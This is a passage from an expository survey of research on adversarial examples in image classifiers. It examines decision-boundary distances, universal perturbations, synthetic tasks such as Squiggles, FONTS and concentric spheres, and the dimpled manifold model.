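| Length of change | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
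|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.40% | 87.20% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |

The reported accuracy at length zero is 95.25%, even though all 100 images started with the correct label. The reported figures match the share of the 100 images that kept their label, multiplied by the network's accuracy on ordinary test images. For the standard network, 1.91% then corresponds to two images keeping their label and 10.48% to eleven, so a change of length 0.25 flips 98 images along the first direction and 89 along the tenth. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values, moves each value by about one brightness step.

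For every image, Paiton and colleagues found 50 directions that lead to the decision boundary. The distance to the boundary grew more and more slowly after the first few, and even the fiftieth change was generally too small to notice in the standard network. A linear classifier could not produce this pattern. With ten classes, it has at most nine flat boundaries between the correct class and the others. Each step of an exact search uses up one of the directions that lead to them, so the search would end after at most nine steps.

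They also tested 100 random mixtures of the directions around each image and found that the boundary usually stayed close between them. For one image, the average distance within the 50-dimensional subspace was only 0.0933. However, they had to leave out mixtures for which the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range, up to 60% of them for the standard network. The omitted distances were probably longer than average, so the boundary may be somewhat further away between the 50 directions than the figures suggest.

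Fifty directions are only 1.6% of the 3,072 available. The search stopped there to limit computation, so the total could be much higher, or the distances could start to grow quickly just beyond the fiftieth. The distances grew faster on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, where the boundary is nearby in far fewer directions than it is for the CIFAR-10 photographs. A change of length 2 reduced the standard network's accuracy on MNIST to 1.77% along the first direction but only to 93.55% along the tenth. For more than 95% of the digits, the search found fewer than 30 directions. Paiton and colleagues suggest that this is because most pixels in the digits are near the limits of the valid range, which rules out many changes.

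Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are not isolated, and the CIFAR-10 results support this well. The results are also consistent with Szegedy's other idea, that adversarial examples have very low probability, because a region can extend through 50 dimensions of a 3,072-dimensional space and still be almost impossible to hit by chance.

They also measured the curvature of the boundary, using 50 of the images and ten directions for each. The boundary curved more between an image and its adversarial example than between two test images, and adversarial training made it flatter in both places. It also curved more within the subspaces found by the attack than within random ones. On average, then, the boundary is flatter at crossings where the label should change than at those where it should not, and this difference is separate from steepness. Because these are averages,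 they don't show whether curvature could identify a single crossing as adversarial.

### Why random noise seldom finds the boundary

Noise rarely crosses even a very close boundary because of the square-root rule described earlier, which Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had already shown for linear classifiers. The later paper by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard also gives a general formula for searches with limited freedom. Let r be the distance to the nearest boundary in a space of n dimensions. If an attacker may search only within k randomly chosen dimensions, the shortest change that flips the label has a length of about

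r · √(n/k)

When k = n, this is the ordinary worst case, and when k = 1, it is a random direction. For CIFAR-10, n is 3,072, and its square root is about 55, so an image 0.1 from the boundary would typically need a random change of about 5.5 to cross it.

The proof requires the boundary between each relevant pair of classes to be very flat. Flatness here is the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary from one side without crossing it, measured at the point where that ball is smallest. This radius must be at least 5n/k times r. For a random direction and an image 0.1 from the boundary, the radius must exceed 1,500, while the greatest possible distance between two CIFAR-10 images is about 55. Real boundaries might not be this flat, and the authors checked the curvature only in two-dimensional slices.

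The scaling nevertheless matched experiments well. Fawzi and colleagues tested four combinations of network and dataset, restricting the search to between a quarter and a hundredth of the dimensions. The average distance to the boundary was never more than 10% above the formula's prediction. In another test, they allowed only changes made by combining shifted and resized versions of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". They still found a change too faint to see that made the network label the image a pineapple.

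As in the toy network, an image can therefore keep its label in many tests with random noise, even though a perturbation dozens of times smaller would change it.

### One change for most photographs

An attack normally computes a new change for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single change that would alter the label of most images. They started with no change and went through 10,000 training photographs one at a time. Whenever the current change failed to alter a photograph's label, they added the smallest extra change that would bring that photograph to the decision boundary, then reduced the total if it exceeded a fixed size.

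A single universal change with a maximum length of 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average image vector, altered the labels of 82.0% to 90.3% of 50,000 new photographs in six networks. Random changes of the same length altered only 10% of the labels in the one network where the researchers made this comparison. They estimate that a random change would need a length of about 20,000 to alter the labels of most images. By the square-root rule, a change tailored to one image would need a length of roughly 50. The universal change is thus about 40 times as long as a tailored one and a tenth as long as a random one.

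The reason seems to be that the boundaries near different photographs face in similar directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the smallest change that altered the label of each of many photographs. Each such change is perpendicular to the boundary at the point where it reaches it, and a relatively small number of shared directions accounted for much of the variation among the changes. A random combination of the 100 most important directions altered the labels of nearly 38% of photographs not used to choose the directions. If the boundaries did not share orientations, it should have done little better than ordinary noise.

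Some of this structure carries over between networks. A universal change computed for VGG-19 altered more than half of the labels in each of the other five networks. Within one network, most of the altered photographs received one of a few "dominant" labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect that these labels occupy large regions of the input space.

A direction that changes the network's label for more than 80% of new photographs is a general feature of how the network divides up its inputs. This weakens one defence of inferring semantic boundaries from sharp transitions, which is that an attack finds a freak direction for each image. Somebody still has to search for the shared direction once, so universal changes don't make such paths common among ordinary inputs. Separate evidence is needed to tell whether the shared directions leave the data manifold or carry some meaning that people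 overlook.

### How far apart the classes are

A boundary at a distance of 0.1 or 0.25 is close only relative to some other distance. One useful comparison is the distance between images of different classes, because a boundary has to pass somewhere between them.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart images of different classes are in four datasets. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, which is also how the usual limit on CIFAR-10 attacks is measured. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, and the closest test and training images from different classes were 0.220 apart. The attack limit is 0.031, about a seventh of either distance. A boundary halfway between the classes could therefore stay at least 0.106 away from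 every training image. Yet their standard network, like the one that Salvatore and colleagues examined, classified no test images correctly when attacked at the 0.031 limit.

The other datasets showed a similar separation, apart from a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. Yang and colleagues also proved that when classes are this far apart, a classifier can exist that makes no errors near the images. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, the classifier can score each class by an image's distance from the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and choose the class with the lowest score. An image of a cat then has a score of 0 for "cat" and at least 2 for every other class. Moving the image by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so "cat" still has the lowest score.

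The scores of this classifier change gradually everywhere, including at its boundaries, so correct boundaries between classes don't have to be sharp transitions. But because the proof assumes that the classifier is built from every possible member of each class, it doesn't show how to learn such a classifier from a limited set of images. In the same paper, the best defence tested on CIFAR-10 reached only 52.32% accuracy under attack.

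These distances don't convert directly to the straight-line lengths in the table above. If two images differ by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, their straight-line distance is at least 0.212, which is less than 0.25. The true minimum is probably much larger, because different photographs usually differ in many pixels. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) provides some support, using straight-line distance and 2,000 images from each of two CIFAR-10 classes to calculate the lowest error any classifier could achieve under attack. Yang and colleagues summarise the result as a minimum error of zero at typical attack sizes, so overlapping classes don't cause the standard network's errors.

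Human judgment is another, less exact measure. Paiton and colleagues found no single length at which a change starts to affect what people see. For the adversarially trained network, a ship altered by 1.12 could pass for a car at first glance, while a horse altered by 1.2 was still clearly a horse. The standard network changed its label for nearly all images at a quarter of those lengths or less, so it is safe to claim that the correct label stayed the same. That claim is less secure for the adversarially trained network, which kept its label for 40 of the 100 images along the first direction even at a length of 1.

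### Whether the output jumps at the boundary

These measurements establish that a boundary is close, but most of them record only where the top label changes, not how much the output changes on the way or whether it changes suddenly. The label can change without the network becoming confident in the wrong answer. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a shallow network whose units respond strongly only near particular points. It got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits.

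In ordinary networks, high confidence in wrong labels implies a large change in the probabilities, but the raw scores behind them may change quite steadily. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the raw scores for their image of a 4 as they increased ε, and got lines made of straight segments. The softmax function, which converts raw scores into probabilities, can turn a steady change in the scores into a sharp change in the probabilities. The sigmoid did the same in the toy network, where g fell steadily along each path but nearly all of the change in probability occurred in the middle fifth.

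The argument from adversarial examples therefore depends on which output is measured. If the output is a set of probabilities, confident errors after small changes to an image are good evidence of sharp transitions. But Janiak and colleagues measured steps in the final layer's vector, before it is converted into probabilities. Attacks on image classifiers are direct evidence against reading such steps as semantic boundaries only if a similar internal vector also jumps as an image is changed into an adversarial example.

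The available slope measurements don't settle this. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change, and these limits multiply to almost 800,000. They warned that a large upper limit doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist. Yang and colleagues searched near each test image for the largest change in the scores per unit of change in the pixels. The average was 425.71 for a standard CIFAR-10 network and 26.23 for an adversarially trained one. But these values depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by ten would make the slope ten times steeper without moving any boundary. A steady change and a plateau followed by a step can also give the same value.

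Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, offer more direct evidence of plateaus. When they trained networks well past the point of lowest test loss, the slope of the loss away from the boundary was often vanishingly small, and in many cases the computed value was exactly zero. This fits an output that is flat over most of the space and changes mainly near boundaries. But the slope of the loss also vanishes when the probability of the correct label gets close to 1, even if the raw scores are still changing. The one-step attack uses this slope to choose its direction, so it may fail on a plateau even when the boundary is close.

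A better test would record the whole output, in the same units, along paths from images to their nearest adversarial examples and along paths between images of different classes. Paiton and colleagues found directions that would suit the first set of paths, but their published measurements cover the position and shape of the boundary, not how steeply the output changes on the way to it.

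## Artificial tasks in which the true boundary is known

Nobody knows the exact data manifold of natural photographs, so it is hard to tell whether a path to an adversarial example stays on it. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing a program that generates the data. The manifold is then the set of images the program can produce, and a fixed rule gives each image its correct label. An attack can change the program's settings instead of the pixels, so every image it produces lies on the manifold. Such attacks cause few errors in one artificial task, but in another they find an error close to a typical input.

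### Curves that may cross themselves

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, trained a network to tell whether a curve crosses itself. Their generator, Squiggles, samples random numbers (the latent variables), computes 100 points along a curve from them, and turns the points into a 60 × 60 pixel greyscale image. To get the correct label, it joins the points with straight segments and checks whether any segments cross.

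In the version they studied most closely, each curve is a sum of 300 sine waves, and 1,200 latent variables set the waves' sizes, frequencies and phases. The manifold has at most 197 dimensions, because an image depends only on the 200 coordinates of the 100 points, and the generator removes three degrees of freedom by centring and rescaling every curve. The curves are also smooth, since about 95% of the waves complete no more than one and a quarter cycles, so far fewer dimensions probably account for most of the variation.

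The network, a ResNet-34, was trained on 66 million images, each used once, and labelled 98.75% of the test images correctly. The task is not trivial, since accuracy dropped to 97.95% with about 2 million training images and to 89.35% with about 33,000.

An ordinary attack that changed the pixels by a length of 0.15 reduced the accuracy to 12.86%. A change of this length, spread evenly over the 3,600 pixels, would alter each pixel by less than one of the 255 brightness steps.

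Kindermans and Staats then attacked the latent variables. Changing these can create or remove a crossing, so they recomputed the correct label after each attack and counted an error only if the network disagreed with the new label. They tried nine attack lengths, from 0.01875 to 4.8. The most damaging was 0.075, which still left accuracy at 94.8%. Longer attacks did less damage because they often moved a curve far enough past the true boundary to make it a clear example of the other class.

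Lengths in pixel space and latent space have different units, so 0.15 and 0.075 are not directly comparable. The wide range of latent lengths largely solves this problem. But the 94.8% figure may still be too favourable to the network, because it uses one attack length for all images and counts only the endpoint of each attack. A path could pass through a region where the network is wrong, then cross the true boundary into one where it is right again.

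### How far the errors are from the true boundary

The correct label is defined only on the manifold, so Kindermans and Staats measured distance to the true boundary in latent space. They attacked the latent variables with perturbations of increasing length, recomputed the label each time, and recorded the smallest length at which it changed. This length is an upper limit on the distance, since a better search might find a shorter one. They chose the direction using a second network, trained on curves from a different formula, so that the errors of the network under test would not affect the measurement.

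About 6% of ordinary images were within 0.01875 of the true boundary, compared with 53% of the images that the network got wrong without any attack. Since the network's overall error rate is 1.25%, these figures imply that it misclassifies roughly one in ten images this close to the boundary and fewer than one in a hundred of the others. Images that it got wrong after a latent attack were also closer to the boundary than ordinary images, though not as close as those it got wrong without an attack. Images that it got wrong after a pixel attack were about as far from the boundary as ordinary images.

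This pattern makes sense if the network's boundary follows the true one closely, but not exactly, along the manifold. The network is then wrong in the thin gap between the two, and a small latent attack can move a curve into that gap only if the curve starts nearby. In pixel space, the network has a boundary close to almost every image, however far the curve is from gaining or losing a crossing. A pixel attack is therefore about as easy on a curve with one big loop as on one that barely touches itself.

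On this task, if the path stays on the manifold, the network's label usually changes near a place where the correct label also changes. This supports the reply from the data manifold, but in a weaker form than "every transition is semantic", because some of the remaining errors were relatively far from the true boundary. Kindermans and Staats recorded only labels, so their results show where the decision boundary lies but not how steeply the output changes.

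### What training with noise changed

If the network is fragile off the manifold because its training data included no images there, training on such images should help. Kindermans and Staats added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to every pixel during training. The noise had an average length of 4.8, 32 times the length of the attack. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were close to the true boundary, like the network's ordinary errors. The two networks differed only in their training images, so this is good evidence that a lack of training data off the manifold caused most of the fragility.

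Attacks on the noise-trained network concentrated on the parts of the image that matter for the label, whereas attacks on the original network covered the image with a checkerboard pattern. Most of the effect of the attacks on the noise-trained network still came from the component that leads off the manifold. A change that leaves the manifold can therefore still be related to what people see in the picture.

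At a resolution of 120 × 120, the network was more robust along the manifold than before, with the most effective latent attack reducing accuracy only from 99.59% to 98.62%. But the defence was weaker in pixel space, where the noise-trained network's accuracy under an attack with the same change per pixel fell from 92.84% to 88.52%. The finer resolution gives an attacker four times as many pixels to change without adding to the set of possible curves.

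### Letters in a thousand typefaces

Stutz and colleagues built a similar task called FONTS. Its generator takes a letter from A to J in one of 1,000 typefaces, then shifts, shears, scales and rotates it to make an image of 28 × 28 pixels. Six numbers determine the image for a given letter and typeface (two for shifting, two for shearing, and one each for scaling and rotating), so the images of that letter in that typeface form a six-dimensional surface in 784-dimensional pixel space.

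Stutz and colleagues projected ordinary adversarial examples back onto this surface and found that the adversarial changes leave it almost at a right angle. For each adversarial image, they kept the letter and typeface fixed and searched for the six settings that would produce the most similar image on the surface. The search almost always returned the original image, so the distance to the surface was nearly the full length of the change. A change of length L at an angle θ to a flat surface ends at a distance of L sin θ from it, which equals L only if θ is 90 degrees.

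They explain the angle by the slope of the loss. A well-trained network has a loss close to zero everywhere on the manifold, so the loss is nearly flat in every direction along it. Any remaining slope has to point away from the manifold, and an attack follows that slope.

However, a random change would leave the surface at almost the same angle. On average, only 6/784 of its squared length lies along the surface, which corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees. Random changes seldom cause errors, so the right angle shows where ordinary adversarial examples lie but does not explain why these directions, out of the 778 available, change the label.

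Stutz and colleagues also searched for errors on the manifold by changing the generator's settings. They kept the letter fixed, so the original label stayed the most probable, as their definition of an on-manifold adversarial example requires. Such errors existed but were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.

Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and attacked each network with both methods. With more training images, the latent attack's success rate fell along with the ordinary test error, while the pixel attack's hardly changed. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors (mistakes on new data) found by a search. If they are right, more data should remove most false transitions along the manifold but leave those off it in place.

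In FONTS, training on random perturbations did not make networks robust, which seems to conflict with the result on Squiggles. The difference is probably due to the size of the attacks. In FONTS, attacks and random perturbations could both change each pixel by up to 0.3, while in Squiggles the attack was far shorter than the noise.

Kindermans and Staats point out that FONTS can't show whether errors cluster near the true boundary. Each letter has its own separate surface, so no path along the manifold leads from an A to a B, and every label change along the manifold is an error. Transitions along the manifold can be semantic only where the classes meet on it, as they do in Squiggles.

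### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found on-manifold errors close to typical inputs in an even simpler task. The network has to tell whether a point in 500-dimensional space is at a distance of 1 or 1.3 from the centre. The data manifold is therefore two concentric spheres. Each sphere has 499 dimensions, so a point can leave it only by moving inwards or outwards.

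A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on 50 million random points, made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. An adversarial attack then moved a point in small steps that increased the loss, rescaling it after each step to its original distance from the centre, so the point never left its sphere and its correct label could not change.

The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. Two random points on that sphere are typically about 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. Gilmer and colleagues also took a flat slice through the space along two of the worst directions. The slice cuts the outer sphere in a circle, and the network misclassified every point on that circle.

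These false transitions are also steep. The network's average loss on new points was below one in a billion, so it gave the correct label a probability of almost 1 at a typical point. The difference between the probabilities of the correct and wrong labels therefore fell from nearly 1 to 0 over a distance of 0.18, an average slope of about 5.6. A boundary halfway between the two spheres is 0.15 from each, and the network's boundary was close to this halfway surface in random slices, so the average slope towards the true boundary is about 6.7. With slopes this similar, steepness would hardly help a researcher tell the real boundary from the false one.

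This result is the opposite of what we would expect from the manifold reply. The correct label is constant on each sphere, so every transition along the manifold is false, and a point can reach the real boundary only by leaving the manifold.

### How error rate and dimension limit the distance

A simpler network shows how a classifier can be wrong so close to typical points and still pass a test on millions of them. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network that squares the values in its hidden layer. After a rotation of the input, it computes

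α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and answers "outer sphere" if the sum is above 1. It makes no errors anywhere on the spheres if every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, more than 300 of the 500 coefficients were outside this range, but the network still made no errors on 20 million test points.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 250 of the coefficients are 1.1 and the other 250 are 0.5, so all 500 are wrong. A random point has about half of its squared length in each group of coordinates. The sum is therefore about 0.8 for a random point on the inner sphere and 1.35 for one on the outer sphere, and the network classifies both correctly. It misclassifies a point on the inner sphere only if the coordinates with the coefficient 1.1 hold at least five sixths of the squared length. Fewer than one random point in 10³⁰ meets this condition,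 but an attacker can meet it by moving a typical point a distance of about 0.36.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for any classifier. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

Here Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a bell-curve variable exceeds with probability μ. For an error rate μ of one in a thousand, it is 3.09, so the limit in 500 dimensions is 3.09/√500, or about 0.14.

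The proof relies on an older result that points are, on average, farthest from the errors when the errors form a single round cap at one end of the sphere. Along the line through the centre of the cap, a random point's position has a standard deviation of only 1/√n. Almost all points are therefore close to the equator, and even a cap that covers a thousandth of the sphere must start near it.

Reducing the error rate moves the errors away very slowly. At one error in ten million, the limit is only 0.23. The average distance for the network with no observed errors is 0.18, so its errors appear to be closer than the theorem requires. In networks with error rates high enough to measure, the distances were close to the limit.

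The same kind of reasoning applies to random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that errors on noisy images and adversarial errors are the same phenomenon in two forms. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 per pixel, as in the Squiggles experiment, causes an error 1% of the time. A typical noisy image is then within 0.08 × 2.33, or about 0.19, of an error, although the noise itself has a length of 4.8. This helps explain why attacks on the noise-trained network did more damage than random noise of the same length.

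The theorem doesn't make errors inevitable, because it sets no limit for a classifier with an error rate of zero. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the squaring network on a fresh supply of points, as they had the first network, all 500 coefficients ended up in the correct range. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method, based on distances between points, that classifies almost every point correctly, even under attack, with a modest amount of training data. Two points on the inner sphere are nearly always about 1.41 apart, while a point on the outer sphere is about 1.64 from points on the inner sphere and 1.84 from others on its own. The errors along the spheres therefore come from what the networks learned, and the task doesn't force them.

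Natural data also seem to leave more room for robustness than the spheres do. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains 1% of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, much closer than its error rate requires. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found that real image classes occupy much smaller parts of the input space than theorems of this type usually assume. Attacks still became easier as the resolution increased, and the paper does not establish the cause.

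### Why the tasks disagree

| | Squiggles | FONTS | Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the input | 3,600 | 784 | 500 |
| Dimensions of the manifold | At most 197 | 6 for each letter and typeface | 499 |
| Training examples | 66 million | 250 to 40,000 | 50 million |
| Do the classes meet on the manifold? | Yes | No | No |
| Attacks along the manifold | Few errors, mostly near the true boundary | Fewer errors with more data | Errors close to typical points |

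The dimension of the manifold is probably the most important difference. An attack along the manifold can combine many small changes only if the manifold has many directions. In the sphere theorem, the distance to an error shrinks with the square root of the number of dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues found no errors when they repeated the experiment in 10 to 90 dimensions. The average distance to an error was about 0.7 in 100 dimensions and 0.18 in 500.

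But failing to find errors in low dimensions is weak evidence that there are none. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (2021), Madan, Pfister and colleagues drew two classes of points from two separate boxes and trained networks to over 99% accuracy. Earlier gradient-based attacks had worked on this task only above about 60 dimensions. Madan and colleagues used a gradient-free search and found errors inside the boxes in as few as five dimensions. In 20 dimensions, they found an error near almost every correctly classified point unless the training set was very large. The latent attack on Squiggles was also gradient-based, so a different search might reduce the accuracy below 94.8%.

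The number of training examples has to be judged relative to the dimension of the manifold, because the number alone can't explain the disagreement. It was similar for Squiggles and the spheres. In the box task, going from 20 to 100 dimensions increased the amount of data needed for robustness almost a hundredfold, and in 500 dimensions 10 million points were not enough. The form of the network also matters. On the spheres, the same training procedure produced a perfect solution in the squaring network but left errors in the network with two hidden layers.

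Even the random starting weights can affect a network's robustness. Madan and colleagues took a robust network for the box task and retrained it in several ways. With newly drawn training data, their search found errors near only 8% of the points, but with new starting weights it found them near 99%. Because the task and its correct labels stayed the same, a transition that appears or disappears with the starting weights is a poor guide to where the meaning changes.

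The shape of the true boundary affects where a network's errors can cluster. In Squiggles, they can cluster at curves that are very close to gaining or losing a crossing. On the spheres, every point is equally far from the halfway surface, so no point is harder than another and errors have no particular place to cluster. Kindermans and Staats object that the sphere task has no imperceptible changes, because people can't see a point in 500 dimensions. That is a fair objection to using the spheres as a model of human vision, but it doesn't show that transitions along the manifold are semantic, because the distance from the centre determines the correct label whether or not anyone can see it.

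The spheres and Squiggles also differ in how many more dimensions the input space has than the manifold. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) studied two-layer networks trained on low-dimensional clusters in a higher-dimensional space. They proved that as the number of extra dimensions grows, an off-manifold attack can succeed with ever smaller changes to each input value, while the network still classifies new points from the clusters correctly. They also found that putting a uniform grey border around handwritten digits, which adds pixels but no information, made networks easier to attack.

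Extra dimensions can explain why pixel attacks work so well on Squiggles and FONTS, where nearly all directions lead off the data manifold, but not why networks make errors on the spheres, where only one direction does. Networks therefore have at least two separate weaknesses, and the reply that adversarial examples lie off the manifold addresses only the one that depends on those directions.

### False transitions on ordinary paths

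All these attacks search for errors, so they don't show how often an ordinary path along the manifold meets one, which on the spheres would be almost never. If a path along the inner sphere connects two random points, each point on the path is equally likely to be anywhere on the sphere. On average, the network is therefore wrong on a share of the path equal to its error rate, which is probably below one in a million. The natural-input claim fails for this network even if the whole path has to stay on the manifold, but a researcher who tested only random paths would be very unlikely to notice.

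False transitions can be much more common when a network is less accurate. Madan and colleagues rendered half a million images of three-dimensional objects with random camera positions and lighting. They knew the distribution of both, so they could search for errors within it. Starting from images that a ResNet-18 labelled correctly, they found an error in 71% of cases by moving the camera, by an average of 1.83% of its range, and in 42% of cases by changing the lighting, by an average of 6.52%.

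The same network labelled only 75% of ordinary test images correctly, so false transitions must also occur between views that weren't found by an attack. If the error rate were the same for every object, 37.5% (2 × 0.75 × 0.25) of random pairs of views of one object would have one right and one wrong label. The share would be lower if the error rate varied widely between objects. Madan and colleagues saw no clear pattern in the camera positions or lighting that caused errors, but they don't report how the errors were distributed across objects.

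They attribute the errors to the closeness of the true boundary between classes, as in the box task, but acknowledge that this boundary is hard to define for images of objects. The explanation seems less convincing for these images, because moving a camera around a chair doesn't turn it into a different object, although an unusual angle can make it hard to recognise. Madan and colleagues recorded whether the label changed but not how steeply the scores did, so the scores may have changed gradually in some cases. If they changed sharply in many cases, that also counts against the statistical claim, at least for networks that still make many ordinary errors.

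## Photographs and the boundary that follows the image manifold

Unlike in the artificial tasks, researchers have to estimate the image manifold for natural photographs, usually with another neural network. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) used such an estimate to argue, in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, that a classifier's decision boundary runs close alongside the whole manifold. If they are right, photographs can lie on broad plateaus and still be very close to a boundary.

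### From a random boundary to shallow dimples

The model describes training with two classes, such as cats and guacamole. Before training, the boundary has a random orientation. Suppose that everything below it is labelled "guacamole". Where the boundary passes above the image manifold, mislabelled cats move it down, and where it passes below, mislabelled guacamole pictures move it up. This clinging phase quickly brings the boundary close to the manifold. In the slower dimpling phase, further corrections bend the boundary slightly, so that it passes just below each cat and just above each picture of guacamole.

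Shamir and colleagues also expect the output to be steep at right angles to the manifold, because a steep slope lets very shallow dimples separate the classes. As an invented example, suppose the raw score for "cat" is 50(z + h), where z is the height above the manifold and h is 0.1 at every picture of a cat and −0.1 at every picture of guacamole. A cat picture on the manifold has a score of 5, or a probability of 0.993, and the boundary is 0.1 units below it. If the slope were 1 instead of 50, the boundary would have to be 5 units below the picture to give the same confidence.

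As in the toy network, the output stays flat from one cat to another but drops steeply when the image moves off the manifold. Lowering z by 0.2 takes the probability from 0.993 to 0.007. If the nearest picture of guacamole is 10 units away, the same change in probability along the manifold takes 50 times the distance. A researcher who looked for the steepest transitions would therefore find the ones that do not mark semantic boundaries.

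*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) makes a related argument for why accuracy on the manifold gives so little protection. A network that withstands every change up to length ε must classify correctly throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold. This tube has as many dimensions as the input space, however few the manifold has.

Shamir and colleagues observed both phases directly in small networks, using data that lay on a line in two dimensions or on a plane in three. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they could only track the average distance from test images to the boundary. This distance fell during the first few passes through the training data, then fluctuated without falling further. The result fits the model, but a network that became more sensitive in all directions could produce the same curve. The distance was also quite small before training.

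### Attack distances on and off an estimated manifold

Shamir and colleagues estimated the manifold with autoencoders, which compress an image into a code of k numbers and then rebuild the image from the code. For each test image, they changed each number in the code slightly, one at a time, and recorded how the rebuilt image changed. These k changes in the image span a flat k-dimensional subspace, which they used as their estimate of the manifold near that image. They trained the CIFAR-10 autoencoder only on planes and cars, and the one for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, only on goldfish and white sharks.

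They then attacked each image in three ways: without restriction, using only directions in the subspace, and using only directions at right angles to it. The table gives the average length of the change that altered the label. The last column gives the length predicted for an attack restricted to k randomly chosen directions, calculated by applying the √(n/k) rule of Fawzi and colleagues to the unrestricted length.

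| | Pixel values (n) | Manifold dimensions (k) | Unrestricted | Off the manifold | On the manifold | Predicted for k random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 7.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 1.47 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 0.97 |

Adversarial changes restricted to the estimated manifold had to be 3.6 to 6.2 times as long as unrestricted ones, whereas excluding the manifold's directions barely affected the length needed. Shamir and colleagues take this as support for their model.

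### Would any subspace give the same result?

The predictions in the last column weaken this evidence considerably. An attacker restricted to a few directions needs a larger change, whichever directions those are. The manifold's directions were about twice as effective on MNIST as the rule predicts for random ones, and slightly more effective on ImageNet. The network seemed harder to fool along the manifold than in a random subspace only on CIFAR-10. There, the on-manifold attack moved in steps of length 1.2 and stopped at the first change of label, so it could easily have overshot the boundary by more than the 0.4 difference from the prediction.

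Shamir and colleagues do compare adversarial changes with random ones when measuring the angle between the change and the manifold. Their average ratios imply that about 7.4% of the squared length of an ordinary adversarial change lay along the manifold on MNIST, 3.2% on CIFAR-10 and 3.3% on ImageNet. For a random change, the figures would be 2.0%, 4.2% and 2.4%. Again, CIFAR-10 is the only dataset where adversarial changes lay less along the manifold than random ones would, and the difference is small.

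They also found that the part of the change along the manifold produced only 8%, 4% and 2% of the total effect on the scores. This adds little, because in a nearly linear network a part's share of the effect equals its share of the change's squared length.

*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) derives lower bounds on how often attacks within any given subspace succeed. The bounds depend on the size of the output relative to its slope, and on how well the subspace aligns with the directions of steepest change. So to show that the manifold is special, a researcher has to find that it aligns with those directions less well than other subspaces of equal dimension. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) describes a baseline of this kind for ImageNet, using attacks that may change only randomly chosen pixel values.

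Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, largely avoided the problem of dimension when comparing the two kinds of direction. They also estimated the manifold of CIFAR-10 with an autoencoder, but they changed the images randomly by a fixed amount, either along the manifold or at right angles to it. Having more directions to choose from doesn't make a random change more effective. With ordinary training, the network's output still changed more off the manifold than on it. This is better evidence that the manifold matters to the network, at least on CIFAR-10.

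Training for robustness reversed the order. As Srinivas and colleagues penalised steep slopes more heavily, the output first became less sensitive to changes off the manifold, while its sensitivity along it stayed about the same. Sensitivity along the manifold fell only under stronger penalties, and accuracy fell with it. This makes sense because a classifier has to respond to some changes along the manifold to tell the classes apart, but it can ignore the other directions without losing accuracy on natural images.

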